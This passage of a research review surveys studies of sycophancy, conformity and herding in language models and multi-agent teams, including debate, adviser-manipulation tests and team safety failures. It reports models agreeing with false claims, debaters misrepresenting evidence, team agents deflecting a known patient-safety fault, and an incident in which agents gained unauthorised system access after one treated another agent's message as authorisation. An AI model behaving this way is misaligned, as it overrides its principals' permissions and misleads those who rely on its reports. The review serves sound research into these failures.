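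The test also put the instruction at some disadvantage, because models were told to ask for reasons but the scripted users never answered questions. An agent that could get a reply or look up a textbook might accept many of the corrections that models rejected here.

### Training that rewards agreement

The usual explanation for a model agreeing against its own knowledge is its training. After a model has learned from text, developers commonly show people pairs of its responses, record which ones they prefer, and train the model to produce more like them. If people prefer responses that agree with them, the model learns to agree. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined such preference data and, according to Wang and colleagues, found biases that train models to side with users rather than give accurate information. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026)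 cites earlier work by Ethan Perez and colleagues showing that preference training can amplify sycophancy.

Preference training can't be the only cause. Wang and colleagues' seven models included OPT and Pythia, which were released without it, and all seven agreed with the user's wrong answer at least 46.6% of the time. A model that has only learned to continue text may repeat an answer simply because it has just appeared, much as Hu and Qu's models adopted answers attributed to nobody.

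Preference training can also reduce sycophancy. Pandey compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base but newer post-training, and found that agreement with false beliefs fell from 39% to 3.5%. In another pair of related models, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B, preference training multiplied such agreement by 3.6. Pandey then trained two small models on 1,000 pairs of responses chosen to discourage sycophancy, which cut sycophancy from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other. The effect apparently depends on which responses the training rewards. These figures don't show whether models that agreed with fewer false beliefs had become better at telling true claims from false ones or just less willing to agree in general.

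### What a model represents when it agrees

Some researchers have examined models' internal activations to see whether a model that gives a wrong answer still represents the right one. A language model processes text through successive layers, and the activations at the last layer determine the next word. A method called the logit lens decodes an earlier layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, which gives a rough idea of which answer the model favours at that stage.

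Wang and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The model developed a clear preference for the correct answer between about layers 16 and 19 when the prompt contained no opinion, but it never developed that preference when the prompt included a user's wrong opinion. This seems to count against the idea that the model settles on the right answer and then hides it.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered correctly until a user stated a wrong opinion. They ran the models with and without the opinion, replaced activations from the first run with those from the second, one layer at a time, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. At around layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion reached the position where the model writes its answer.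 A few attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, carried it there. The answer took shape from layer 17. Later heads, which would normally have fetched the correct answer, fetched the user's answer instead.

Disabling the heads that carried the opinion removed most of the agreement in Llama and barely affected its accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads. The heads responded to whatever answer the user favoured, even when the user described it without naming it, so they seem to carry what the user thinks, whether or not it is true. Disabling them is therefore not a clear cure, because the model would probably miss correct opinions too, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

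Other evidence suggests that models do register that the claim is false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's agreement with true claims to its agreement with false ones, using facts and sums that the model knew, such as 18 − 12. The words of agreement can be identical in both cases. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B the activations were almost identical too, but by the middle layers a simple measure separated true from false agreement almost perfectly. Adding a suitable vector to the activations increased agreement with false claims but left agreement with true ones almost unchanged.

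This last result suggests that a remedy could in principle reduce a model's agreement with false claims while preserving its agreement with true ones. The main experiment did not show this. Without intervention, the model hardly ever agreed with false claims, so Vennemeyer and colleagues could only raise that rate.

Pandey argues that models detect a user's error and agree anyway. In 12 open models, many of the attention heads that responded most to whether a plain statement was false also responded most to whether a user's belief was false. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging plain statements stayed at about 70%, so the heads appear to help the model resist agreeing with false beliefs. The heads survived the training that reduced sycophancy, which seems to have changed how the models used the heads'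 error signal more than the signal itself. In three models, a detector built on this signal ranked a false case above a true one about 84% of the time, below the roughly 90%, with few false alarms, that Pandey thinks a usable monitor would need.

Chen and colleagues object that Pandey found these heads by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads probably reflect truth rather than the user's influence. This is a fair criticism of Pandey's account of how users sway a model, but it does not refute the main claim. The two sets of findings are also compatible, because a model can fail to retrieve "Canberra" after a user says "Sydney" and still carry some sign that "Sydney" is wrong. If so, asking the model whether the claim is true might get a better answer than repeating the question.

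### From users to peers

Preference training rewards pleasing users, who are also entitled to direct an agent, so models would be expected to defer more to users than to other agents. Wang and colleagues found some support for this: the models they tested agreed with a user who said "I believe" more often than with a third person whose belief the prompt reported, by 13.6 points on average. Messages from other agents usually reach a model in a form closer to the third-person report. But a model that agrees less often isn't necessarily better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the small models in Hu and Qu's study showed almost no ability to do this when the answers came from groups of other people.

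Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the activations of models under pressure from peers. They used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, a question might ask for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, without mentioning Spain. The model answers alone, and then three scripted peers all give a wrong answer, such as Rome. If the model gives in, Ni and Zou check whether its activations still represent Spain, using a refinement of the logit lens that detects concepts a model has not put into words. The score is how often Spain ranks among the 100 most likely words in selected layers, minus the same figure for an unrelated country.

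| Model | Gave in to the peers | Score for those that gave in | Score with the model's first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The models often still represented Spain while answering "Rome", so a group's stated agreement may exaggerate how far its members have been persuaded. I think this is weaker evidence of private disagreement than it appears, because the question mentions the Sagrada Familia, and a model could work out "Spain" from that and still accept the peers' answer. Ni and Zou say they found a retained premise, not a belief. They first tried to read the model's own answer directly, but the method failed even when a coordinator had ordered the model to report a different answer.

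Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's first answer raised the rate at which it gave in from 8% to 89%, so seeing its own answer strongly protected at least this model. This is hard to reconcile with the low conformity rates that Soffer and colleagues found, since their models never saw an earlier answer either.

Agents may also go along with a group in public while holding a different view. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, the prompt gave agents a private opinion that opposed the group's norm. DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Kimi models still conformed more than 83% of the time when the prompt included neither the instruction to fit in nor the statement that others approved. Agents took one another's public statements at face value, so when asked privately what share of the group opposed the norm, they guessed 14 to 38 percentage points below the true figure of 80%.

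Models can also give way without any disagreement. Speakers constantly take things for granted, and hearers usually go along, which linguists call accommodation. Someone who says that her sister is visiting doesn't expect to have to prove that she has a sister. The AI Village's mailing list started this way, when o3 told another agent to look it up without arguing that it existed. Ni and Zou cite a study in which a model that went along with a false assumption still represented the true fact, and another in which models adopted answers from tools, users and other agents that they had already rejected when asked to check them. In such cases the model already has what it needs to catch the error, but nothing in the conversation prompts it to check.

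## Experiments with groups whose members influence one another

Experiments with scripted peers usually end when the model gives way, but in a working group its new answer becomes evidence for the next agent. Gong and colleagues studied a single handoff, which passes an error on once. In a group that keeps talking, the error can also return to the agent that made it. Suppose agent A makes a mistake, B and C adopt it, and A reads their answers in the next round. A now sees two peers agreeing with it and cannot tell from their messages that they got the answer from A.

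*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which seven agents judged a claim about whether spiders approach people. Four began with the right answer and three with the wrong one, all with confidence between 0.55 and 0.63. After three rounds, the group had settled on the wrong answer. One agent that had started with the right answer now held the wrong one with 0.80 confidence, and another cited the network's agreement as its justification.

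### How a cascade starts

The economists Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this kind of failure in 1992. In a simple version, agents choose between two answers one after another. Each has private evidence that is right two thirds of the time, and each sees the earlier agents' choices but not their evidence. If the earlier choices and an agent's private evidence support the two answers equally, the agent follows its private evidence.

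If the first two agents both choose B, the third should choose B even when its own evidence favours A, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Later agents therefore learn nothing about its evidence from its choice, so the fourth agent and all those after it are in the same position as the third. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. Two agents in a row are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9, so one group in five settles on the wrong answer, however many agents join. If 101 such agents voted before seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

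Each agent in this example gives the others' choices the weight they deserve, but the group still loses most of its information because the choices don't reveal the evidence behind them. A test of how one model responds to a fixed set of messages can't show this loss, although it can show how readily the model would follow the group.

### Thirteen models and 48 songs

Hashemi and colleagues looked for cascades in groups of language model agents by adapting Music Lab, an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Participants in Music Lab could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands, and some could see how often others had downloaded each song.

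Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs for the models and gave them only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. The agent saw all the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to that song's count.

The researchers ran 17 separate "worlds" for each of 13 models, with 168,480 agents in all. In one world, 1,440 agents chose songs without knowing what others had recommended. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received, and the songs were listed in random order. In another eight worlds of the same size, agents also saw the counts, but the songs were listed from most to least recommended. Agents never exchanged messages.

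The main measure compares each song's share of recommendations in a world with visible counts, p, with its share in the independent world, q:

divergence = Σ p × log(p/q)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of shares match. A song that rose from 2% to 20% of recommendations would add 0.46 to it. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when agents saw counts, and about four times when the songs were also ranked. The eight models without built-in reasoning diverged further than the five reasoning models, by a factor of 2.4 with counts alone and 3.2 with ranking. When songs were ranked, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as high as the human figure.

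A second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between worlds that started out identical. It was close to zero for every model when counts were not visible. When counts were visible, the non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people, and the reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people. Three reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly more predictable than people when the songs were ranked.

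The first few agents had a lasting influence. The table shows how strongly songs' popularity correlated with independent choices, and how strongly the first 30 agents' choices correlated with later agents' choices.

| Group | Independent choices: counts shown | Independent choices: ranked | First 30 agents: counts shown | First 30 agents: ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
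| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

For GPT-5, all four correlations are high, as would be expected if early and late agents simply had similar preferences. Gemma's later agents reproduced the first agents' ranking almost perfectly, even though that ranking was only weakly related to what Gemma agents chose independently.

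More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a composite capability score was −0.85 with ranked songs and −0.55 with counts alone, the latter just short of statistical significance. For unpredictability relative to each model's own baseline, the correlations were −0.73 and −0.72. The comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of reasoning, because the reasoning models had an average capability score of 32 and the others 11. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but warn that harder tasks, persuasion and social pressure could increase herding.

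They also split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half to check whether the cascades corrected themselves. Among people, the later half was closer to independent taste in 15 of 16 worlds. Among models, the later half was not consistently closer or farther, and with ranked songs the average change was close to zero. A longer run might still have produced a correction.

The comparison with people is rough. People heard the songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded songs for themselves, whereas agents read lyrics, always sampled four and recommended songs to others. Hashemi and colleagues therefore call the human data a qualitative benchmark and say a matched experiment on people is needed. They suspect that the ranked condition understates the difference between people and models, because people strongly favoured songs near the top of even a random list and most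 models did not.

However, the ninefold figure may overstate the gap between models and people. Divergence becomes large when recommendations move to songs that received few when choices were independent, and the models' independent choices were already much more concentrated than people's. The gap in unpredictability, which doesn't depend on the independent shares in this way, is much smaller.

Songs also have no correct answer. The experiment measures how readily agents follow a crowd, which is closer to readiness to concede than to discrimination. It shows most clearly that small early differences can determine what a population of agents ends up endorsing.

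Such cascades may be predictable without simulating the whole population. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how likely one agent was to share a post depending on how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. Using these measurements, a standard model of spreading on networks predicted the cascades in full simulations. The predictions failed when the measurements ignored how many of those accounts had shared the post, so a single-agent test has to reproduce the agent's social setting.

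### Debate compared with voting

Debaters exchange reasons as well as choices, which should make it easier to catch an early error. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual format, in which agents revise their answers over a few rounds. Debate beat single models on six tests of reasoning and factual accuracy.

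Later researchers used a stricter comparison, testing debate against a majority vote among several agents that had not discussed the question. Such a vote already improves accuracy, so the discussion itself helps only if debate does better than the vote. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran two rounds of debate in ten groups of three agents. The table shows the accuracy of the majority answer before and after debate in five of those groups.

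| Group | Commonsense questions | Academic questions | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| 3 Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Mistral-7B | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

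Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and task, including all ten on commonsense questions, though many of the changes were small. Agents gave up correct answers most often when no peer agreed with them. Telling them they would earn a payoff for each correct answer did not significantly reduce these losses.

Wynn and colleagues also found that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This alone doesn't show that agents discriminate badly, because it depends on how many answers were right to start with. If a is the share of correct answers before a round, then:

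change in accuracy = (1 − a) × beneficial revision − a × harmful revision

When agents are 80% accurate, debate lowers their accuracy if they correct wrong answers at less than four times the rate at which they abandon right ones. Debate can therefore harm the performance of agents that are already good at a task, even if they are much more likely to accept true claims than false ones.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025) models debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current one. According to this theory, discussion changes agents' answers without making them more likely to be right, and the gains credited to debate come from the vote. Over five rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was roughly flat in some subjects, such as medicine, where it stayed at 80%. But it fell from 49% to 40% in formal logic, which is worse than the theory predicts.

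*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with single agents and with voting on 23 open models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points wherever there was room to improve. But a vote over nine independent answers from the same model did just as well, and on commonsense questions it did 2.3 points better. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

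In these debates, corrections outnumbered harmful changes, contrary to what Wynn and colleagues found. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Some earlier results may have made debate look worse than it is, because long transcripts can exceed the amount of text a model can take in without warning the experimenter. Debate initially scored 1.8 points below voting in Ferreira and colleagues' own data, but matched it once they fixed this problem.

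### What debate does to agreement

Extra rounds of debate give agents more time to think as well as their peers' answers to read. To separate these effects, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, had three copies of a model either debate or reconsider their own answers for the same number of rounds. They tested three open models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters each.

Debate raised accuracy over the initial vote by 1.2 points in two models and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 in the third. All three agents also gave the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after debate than after reconsidering alone. An operator who takes unanimity as a sign that an answer is safe would therefore approve more errors after a debate.

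In longer debates, the agents almost stopped acting as independent voters. On questions where they had first disagreed, 94 to 99% of groups were unanimous after 12 rounds, compared with about 36% of groups whose members reconsidered alone. Three debaters were then equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters under the formula for correlated voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without communication. In the shorter debates, groups that first split two to one and then became unanimous chose the initial majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time.

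Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the changes that debate produced were already in place by then, compared with 22% of the changes that agents made alone. Much of the reasoning that followed justified a choice the model had already made, so the transcripts make these changes look more considered than they were.

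The models did take sources into account, however. In a separate test, telling them that a peer had a strong or poor track record influenced them more than calling the peer a professor or a member of the public. They gave less weight to a professor with a poor record than to a peer with no description.

Early agreement may also stop agents from using evidence that arrives later. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that debaters who had agreed prematurely were 1.87 times as likely to leave weak evidence unchallenged afterwards, although they did so in only 5.4% of cases.

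### Sycophancy between debaters

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, attribute such failures to sycophancy, which they define for debaters as putting harmony ahead of the task. They studied disagreements in which at least one agent had the right answer, and counted how often the group failed to agree on it. On commonsense questions, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B failed in 86% of these disagreements, and three copies failed in 49%. Some groups failed because they kept disagreeing, so not every failure involved an agent giving way.

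Another model, GPT-5-mini, scored how far each debater echoed the others without independent reasoning. These scores correlated at 0.90 with how often debaters abandoned correct answers. The correlation is less informative than it looks, because the scorer looked for agents that changed their responses to match others, and abandoning a correct answer usually involves such a change. It also doesn't show whether the same agents were quicker to accept corrections.

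Yao and colleagues then instructed debaters to be more or less agreeable, on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Pairs of peacemakers generally did worst, and the researchers recommend mixing the two types. But the instructions had little effect on accuracy. A Qwen3-32B agent debating a Llama agent scored between 79.0% and 82.1% on commonsense questions, depending on the instructions, while Qwen alone scored 85.5%. Adding a judge to choose between the two debaters' answers had a larger effect, raising accuracy from 81.0% to 86.5%.

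Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) report in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that the goal of the debate also matters. They asked pairs of different models to find errors in GPT-4's responses. Perfectly combining what the two models knew would have removed 18 to 77% of the better model's mistakes. When the debaters sought consensus, a strong model tended to abandon correct judgements in deference to a weaker one. When each had to persuade a judge of an assigned position, they misrepresented evidence and overstated their case.

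In a third version, Chen and colleagues asked the debaters to supply missing evidence and concede good points, and automatically checked their quotations against the source. This version did better on average than either kind of debate and than the stronger model alone. The researchers changed the goal and the rules of evidence together, so the improvement may be due as much to the quotation check as to the cooperation.

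### Teams in which nobody checks

In a debate, every agent sees the disputed answer, but when agents divide a job into parts, they may never discuss a serious fault. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the builders had to choose between them. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

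Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored about 59 points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two models. The second task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of a single agent, or even from a test of the team on another task.

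Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to act less when others present could act instead. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, seen it miss patients and tried to fix it. An agent deflected a problem if it acknowledged the harm but said that someone else should fix it, and rationalised the problem if it argued that no fix was needed. Agents in teams tested less and found fewer problems, and those that found one were less likely to try to fix it.

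The researchers also changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points. It also shows how much of the sepsis gain could be due to testing, finding harm and attempting a fix.

| Arrangement | Sepsis gain | Share accounted for | Recommender gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% | 4.3 |
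| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

The percentages come from a regression. On the sepsis task, a single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 after the researchers controlled for the three behaviours. On the recommender task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so the behaviours may not have caused all of the difference attributed to them. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each program's final score, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

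### Why a safety lead helped when review did not

The manager made the safety lead, one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed it to change any file. On the sepsis task, having a safety lead brought most models' teams close to single-agent scores. Review by dedicated reviewers, fellow programmers or the manager did not reliably do so.

Ordinary reviewers approved one part of the program at a time, and each part could be sound while the whole program missed patients. This can't fully explain the failures, because a safety-focused version that told reviewers to consider the whole system was also unreliable. Those reviewers could request changes but were not responsible for the result. Making every programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to fix anything, did not work reliably either. Another arrangement required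 programmers to report safety concerns to the manager, but someone had to notice a problem first, and the manager could not edit files.

Only the safety lead combined a view of the whole program, the power to change it and sole responsibility for it. Sole responsibility seems especially important, since giving everyone the other two did not close the gap. This is an inference from comparing the arrangements, because Srinivasan and colleagues did not vary the three features one at a time. On the recommender task, the lead alone had no significant effect, and only the combination of lead and document worked fairly consistently.

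The safety score has the same weakness as a measure of resistance alone, because a program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis. On this task, 31% of all runs had perfect scores. The safety document barely changed how often agents tested the program, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the agents' decisions more cautious. The lead got more teams to test and fix their programs. But neither result shows that the programs became better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

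### Failing to check and being persuaded

A programming agent that never runs the finished program may not have encountered a false claim at all, unlike a debating agent that considers a wrong answer and abandons its own correct one. The programming agent has done its part as instructed and left the rest to others. This is often sensible, since an agent that freely rewrote its colleagues' work would cause other problems.

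Conformity tests can't detect this failure, because they present the model with a contradictory claim, which gives it a reason to check. A model could keep every correct answer in such a test and still overlook a fault that no teammate mentions. The remedies also differ, because better discrimination would help the debater but would help the programmer only if someone had assigned it to look for faults.

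The two failures can occur together when an agent reports that its part is finished. Other agents may take this to mean that the whole program works, though the first agent didn't say so. If one of them then tells the manager that the program is ready, the first agent's omission has led to false testimony, and the manager has to decide whether to believe it.

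## Experiments with advisers in realistic tasks

Most experiments on how models respond to others' claims end with a multiple-choice answer, but a manager who hears that a program is ready has to act on that claim, for example by releasing the program or sending it back. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that end in an action, and added an adviser that knew the best action and either recommended it or argued against it.

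### Skill at a puzzle and resistance to bad advice

The February 2026 version of the study used Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Five models played ten puzzles, and each model also served as an adviser with access to a computed solution. Misleading advisers tried to make the player waste moves or trap a box.

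On their own, GPT-5 solved 100% of the Sokoban puzzles and Grok 4 Fast solved 98%. With misleading advisers, GPT-5 still solved about 44 of 50, but Grok 4 Fast solved only about 12. Evidently, being able to solve a puzzle isn't enough to protect a model from an adviser that argues for the wrong move. When the players were told that the adviser might be trying to mislead them, Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well as it had without advice, but Grok 4 Fast still did much worse than it had alone.

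Robinson and colleagues add a point to a player's vigilance score when the player ignores bad advice or follows good advice, and subtract one when it does the opposite. This is meant to stop a model from scoring well by ignoring all advice. But GPT-5, which had the highest score, solved every puzzle without advice. It had no failures for good advice to correct, so its score measures only how well it resisted bad advice.

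Players that resisted bad advice used more tokens than when they played alone. Players that could solve a puzzle alone but failed it when given bad advice generally used fewer. These players may have relied on the adviser for part of the reasoning, although the token counts can't establish that.

### Websites, sale listings and pull requests

The October revision made three everyday tasks the main experiment and used six newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. In web navigation, the agent followed links to find a safe video game demo, and failed if it reached a virus or ran out of moves. Many of the pages came from real scam sites. In online commerce, the agent picked the best of several listings for similar goods, some too good to be true. In code merging, it chose which of several pull requests (proposed changes to a program)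 to accept, and some would have made the program unsafe.

For each decision, the adviser wrote a sentence or two, with instructions to give reasons and not simply ask for trust. In one example, the agent was shopping for a 1969 Chevrolet Camaro. The helpful adviser recommended a car with more than $35,000 of recent professional work and urged caution about a $40,000 convertible priced far below the market. The misleading adviser praised the convertible as rust-free and half the price of the others. The agent could compare either argument with the listings, but it knew only that the recommendation came from "another player".

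| Task | Number of tasks | Success alone | With misleading advice | With good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 4 | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Code merging | 10 | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Online commerce | 10 | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Misleading advice cut the agents' success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and good advice raised it by 19.9. Because the agents started at 71%, their success rate could fall by 71 points but rise by only 29, so the larger drop doesn't mean that bad advice was twice as persuasive. Misleading advice caused 57% of the largest possible drop, and good advice produced 69% of the largest possible gain.

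The task sets are very small. On the four web tasks, one different outcome can change a model's score by 25 points. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 75% to zero on these tasks under misleading advice, but only from 70% to 60% in code merging. In online commerce, it did slightly worse with good advice than with none. Such differences between models could easily be due to chance. The evidence that misleading advice does harm is stronger, because success fell in all 18 combinations of model and task.

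Agents in these tasks also had no trusted check on the claims they received. A shopping agent that read two arguments about a Camaro had to work out for itself which one was sound. In the customer-support test by Basta and colleagues, by contrast, models received the result of the user's verification in a system message, and five of seven never broke the verification policy.

### Rating the advised action

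Agents might follow bad advice because they can't tell a bad action from a good one. To test this, Robinson and colleagues asked the same models to rate the actions that the advisers recommended. They left out the advice, described each action as another agent's plan, and asked for a value between −1 and +1. In web navigation, for example, −1 meant reaching a virus or wasting the path, and +1 meant reaching the goal or making correct progress towards it.

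| Task | Rating of the misleading adviser's action | Rating of the good adviser's action | Success lost to misleading advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | −0.62 | +0.05 | 50.0 points |
| Code merging | −0.32 | +0.92 | 25.8 points |
| Online commerce | −0.48 | +0.65 | 46.1 points |
| Average | −0.47 | +0.54 | 40.6 points |

All six models rated the good actions significantly higher than the bad ones. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can evaluate the advice but trust the adviser anyway, so their lack of vigilance does not come from misjudging actions.

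One pattern in the table supports them. Misleading advice did the least harm in code merging, where models rated bad actions most generously, and the most harm in web navigation, where they rated them most harshly. If poor judgement were the main problem, we would expect the reverse. This is weak evidence at best because there were only three tasks, and the comparison between models suggests the opposite conclusion. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 gave bad actions the lowest ratings and also lost the least to misleading advice.

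A model may also have rated some bad actions highly despite the mean of −0.47, and those may be the ones it was talked into. A stricter test would compare each rating with the choice the same model made on the same task. The models' judgement is imperfect, since they failed 29% of the time with no adviser.

### Whether asking for a judgement changes it

The rating request leaves out the adviser's argument, isolates one action and, in the web task, mentions viruses, so it may also prompt an evaluation that the model doesn't make when it chooses. A model that rates an action −0.6 may not have judged it that way when it followed the advice.

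Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how much the form of the request matters. Eight models answered exam questions and then saw a different answer, with full reasoning, written by another model. In one condition, this answer was presented as a user's reply to the model's own answer. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and had to select the more accurate one. The table shows averages across the eight models and adds this report's usual measures of discrimination and readiness to concede.

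| How the other answer appeared | Accepted when wrong | Accepted when right | Approximate d' | Approximate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a user's reply | 45% | 66% | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| Side by side | 31% | 56% | 0.64 | +0.18 |

Seven of the eight models accepted the other answer less often when they judged it side by side. Most of this change came from models being less ready to concede. Discrimination improved slightly, with the difference between the two acceptance rates rising from 21 to 25 points. GPT-4o mini was the exception and accepted more answers of both kinds as a judge.

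Asking for an evaluation therefore changes what models do, so the ratings in Robinson and colleagues' test can't be taken as a record of what the agents thought while choosing. But a question that merely made models more critical would have lowered their ratings of good and bad actions alike, without producing a gap of a whole point between them. The models must have been able to recognise much of the difference. It remains uncertain whether they recognised it during the task and deferred to the adviser, or never assessed the actions.

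### The same gap without an adviser

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* that agents often fail to use what they know even when no adviser is present, so misplaced trust in an adviser isn't the whole explanation. In one task, an agent has to cancel a customer's flight and knows only the name on the booking, Sophia Silva. Its search returns one reservation, along with a count showing that two match. The agent should open the other reservation or ask which one the user means.

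Of 36 models, 23 cancelled the reservation in view, or took the equivalent action in similar tasks, in more than half of their runs. When the search listed both records, only six did so that often. Most of the models could report the count when asked about it separately, yet most of those still took the action in at least a quarter of their runs. The agents failed to apply this warning sign to their decision, although nobody had argued that the second reservation didn't matter.

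A user's explicit claim sometimes made agents more careful. In another set of tasks, a user asks an agent to delete a folder whose record shows that it contains one item. The figures below cover the 27 models that acted reliably when the folder, or its equivalent, really was empty.

| What the user says | Acts when the record is empty | Acts when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 83% | 67% |
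| The request and "It is empty" | 95% | 28% |

Agents compared the false claim with the record because it was specific enough to check. This made them more willing to act when the claim was true and much less willing when it was false, so they got better at telling true claims from false ones. They more easily accepted an unstated assumption, as happened with the AI Village's mailing list.

Users' claims did not always help. When users added that there was only one reservation, 18 reliable models acted on the wrong assumption in 78% of runs, compared with 65% without the claim. The count contradicted the user in this case too, but the competing reservation was not visible. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent can infer from a count that a second candidate exists, but cannot see that candidate.

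More reasoning reduced the problem. With low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, opened the second record in under 10% of runs. With high effort, it did so in over 90%, acted wrongly in fewer than 5%, and still acted nearly every time when only one record existed. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always opened the second record when the search count included it, and never acted on the wrong assumption.

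These three models are newer than any that Robinson and colleagues tested, so the 40-point loss may overstate how easily the best current agents are misled. However, a count from a search tool is a neutral fact, and an agent that follows up on such a fact might still defer to an adviser that offers reasons to ignore it.

Trust in a peer does seem to explain at least one serious case. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent paused over an action it recognised as unauthorised, then treated another agent's message as authorisation and continued. Nobody had asked the first agent for an evaluation, so the case fits the trust explanation better than the ratings do.

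### A harness that separates the advice from the judgement

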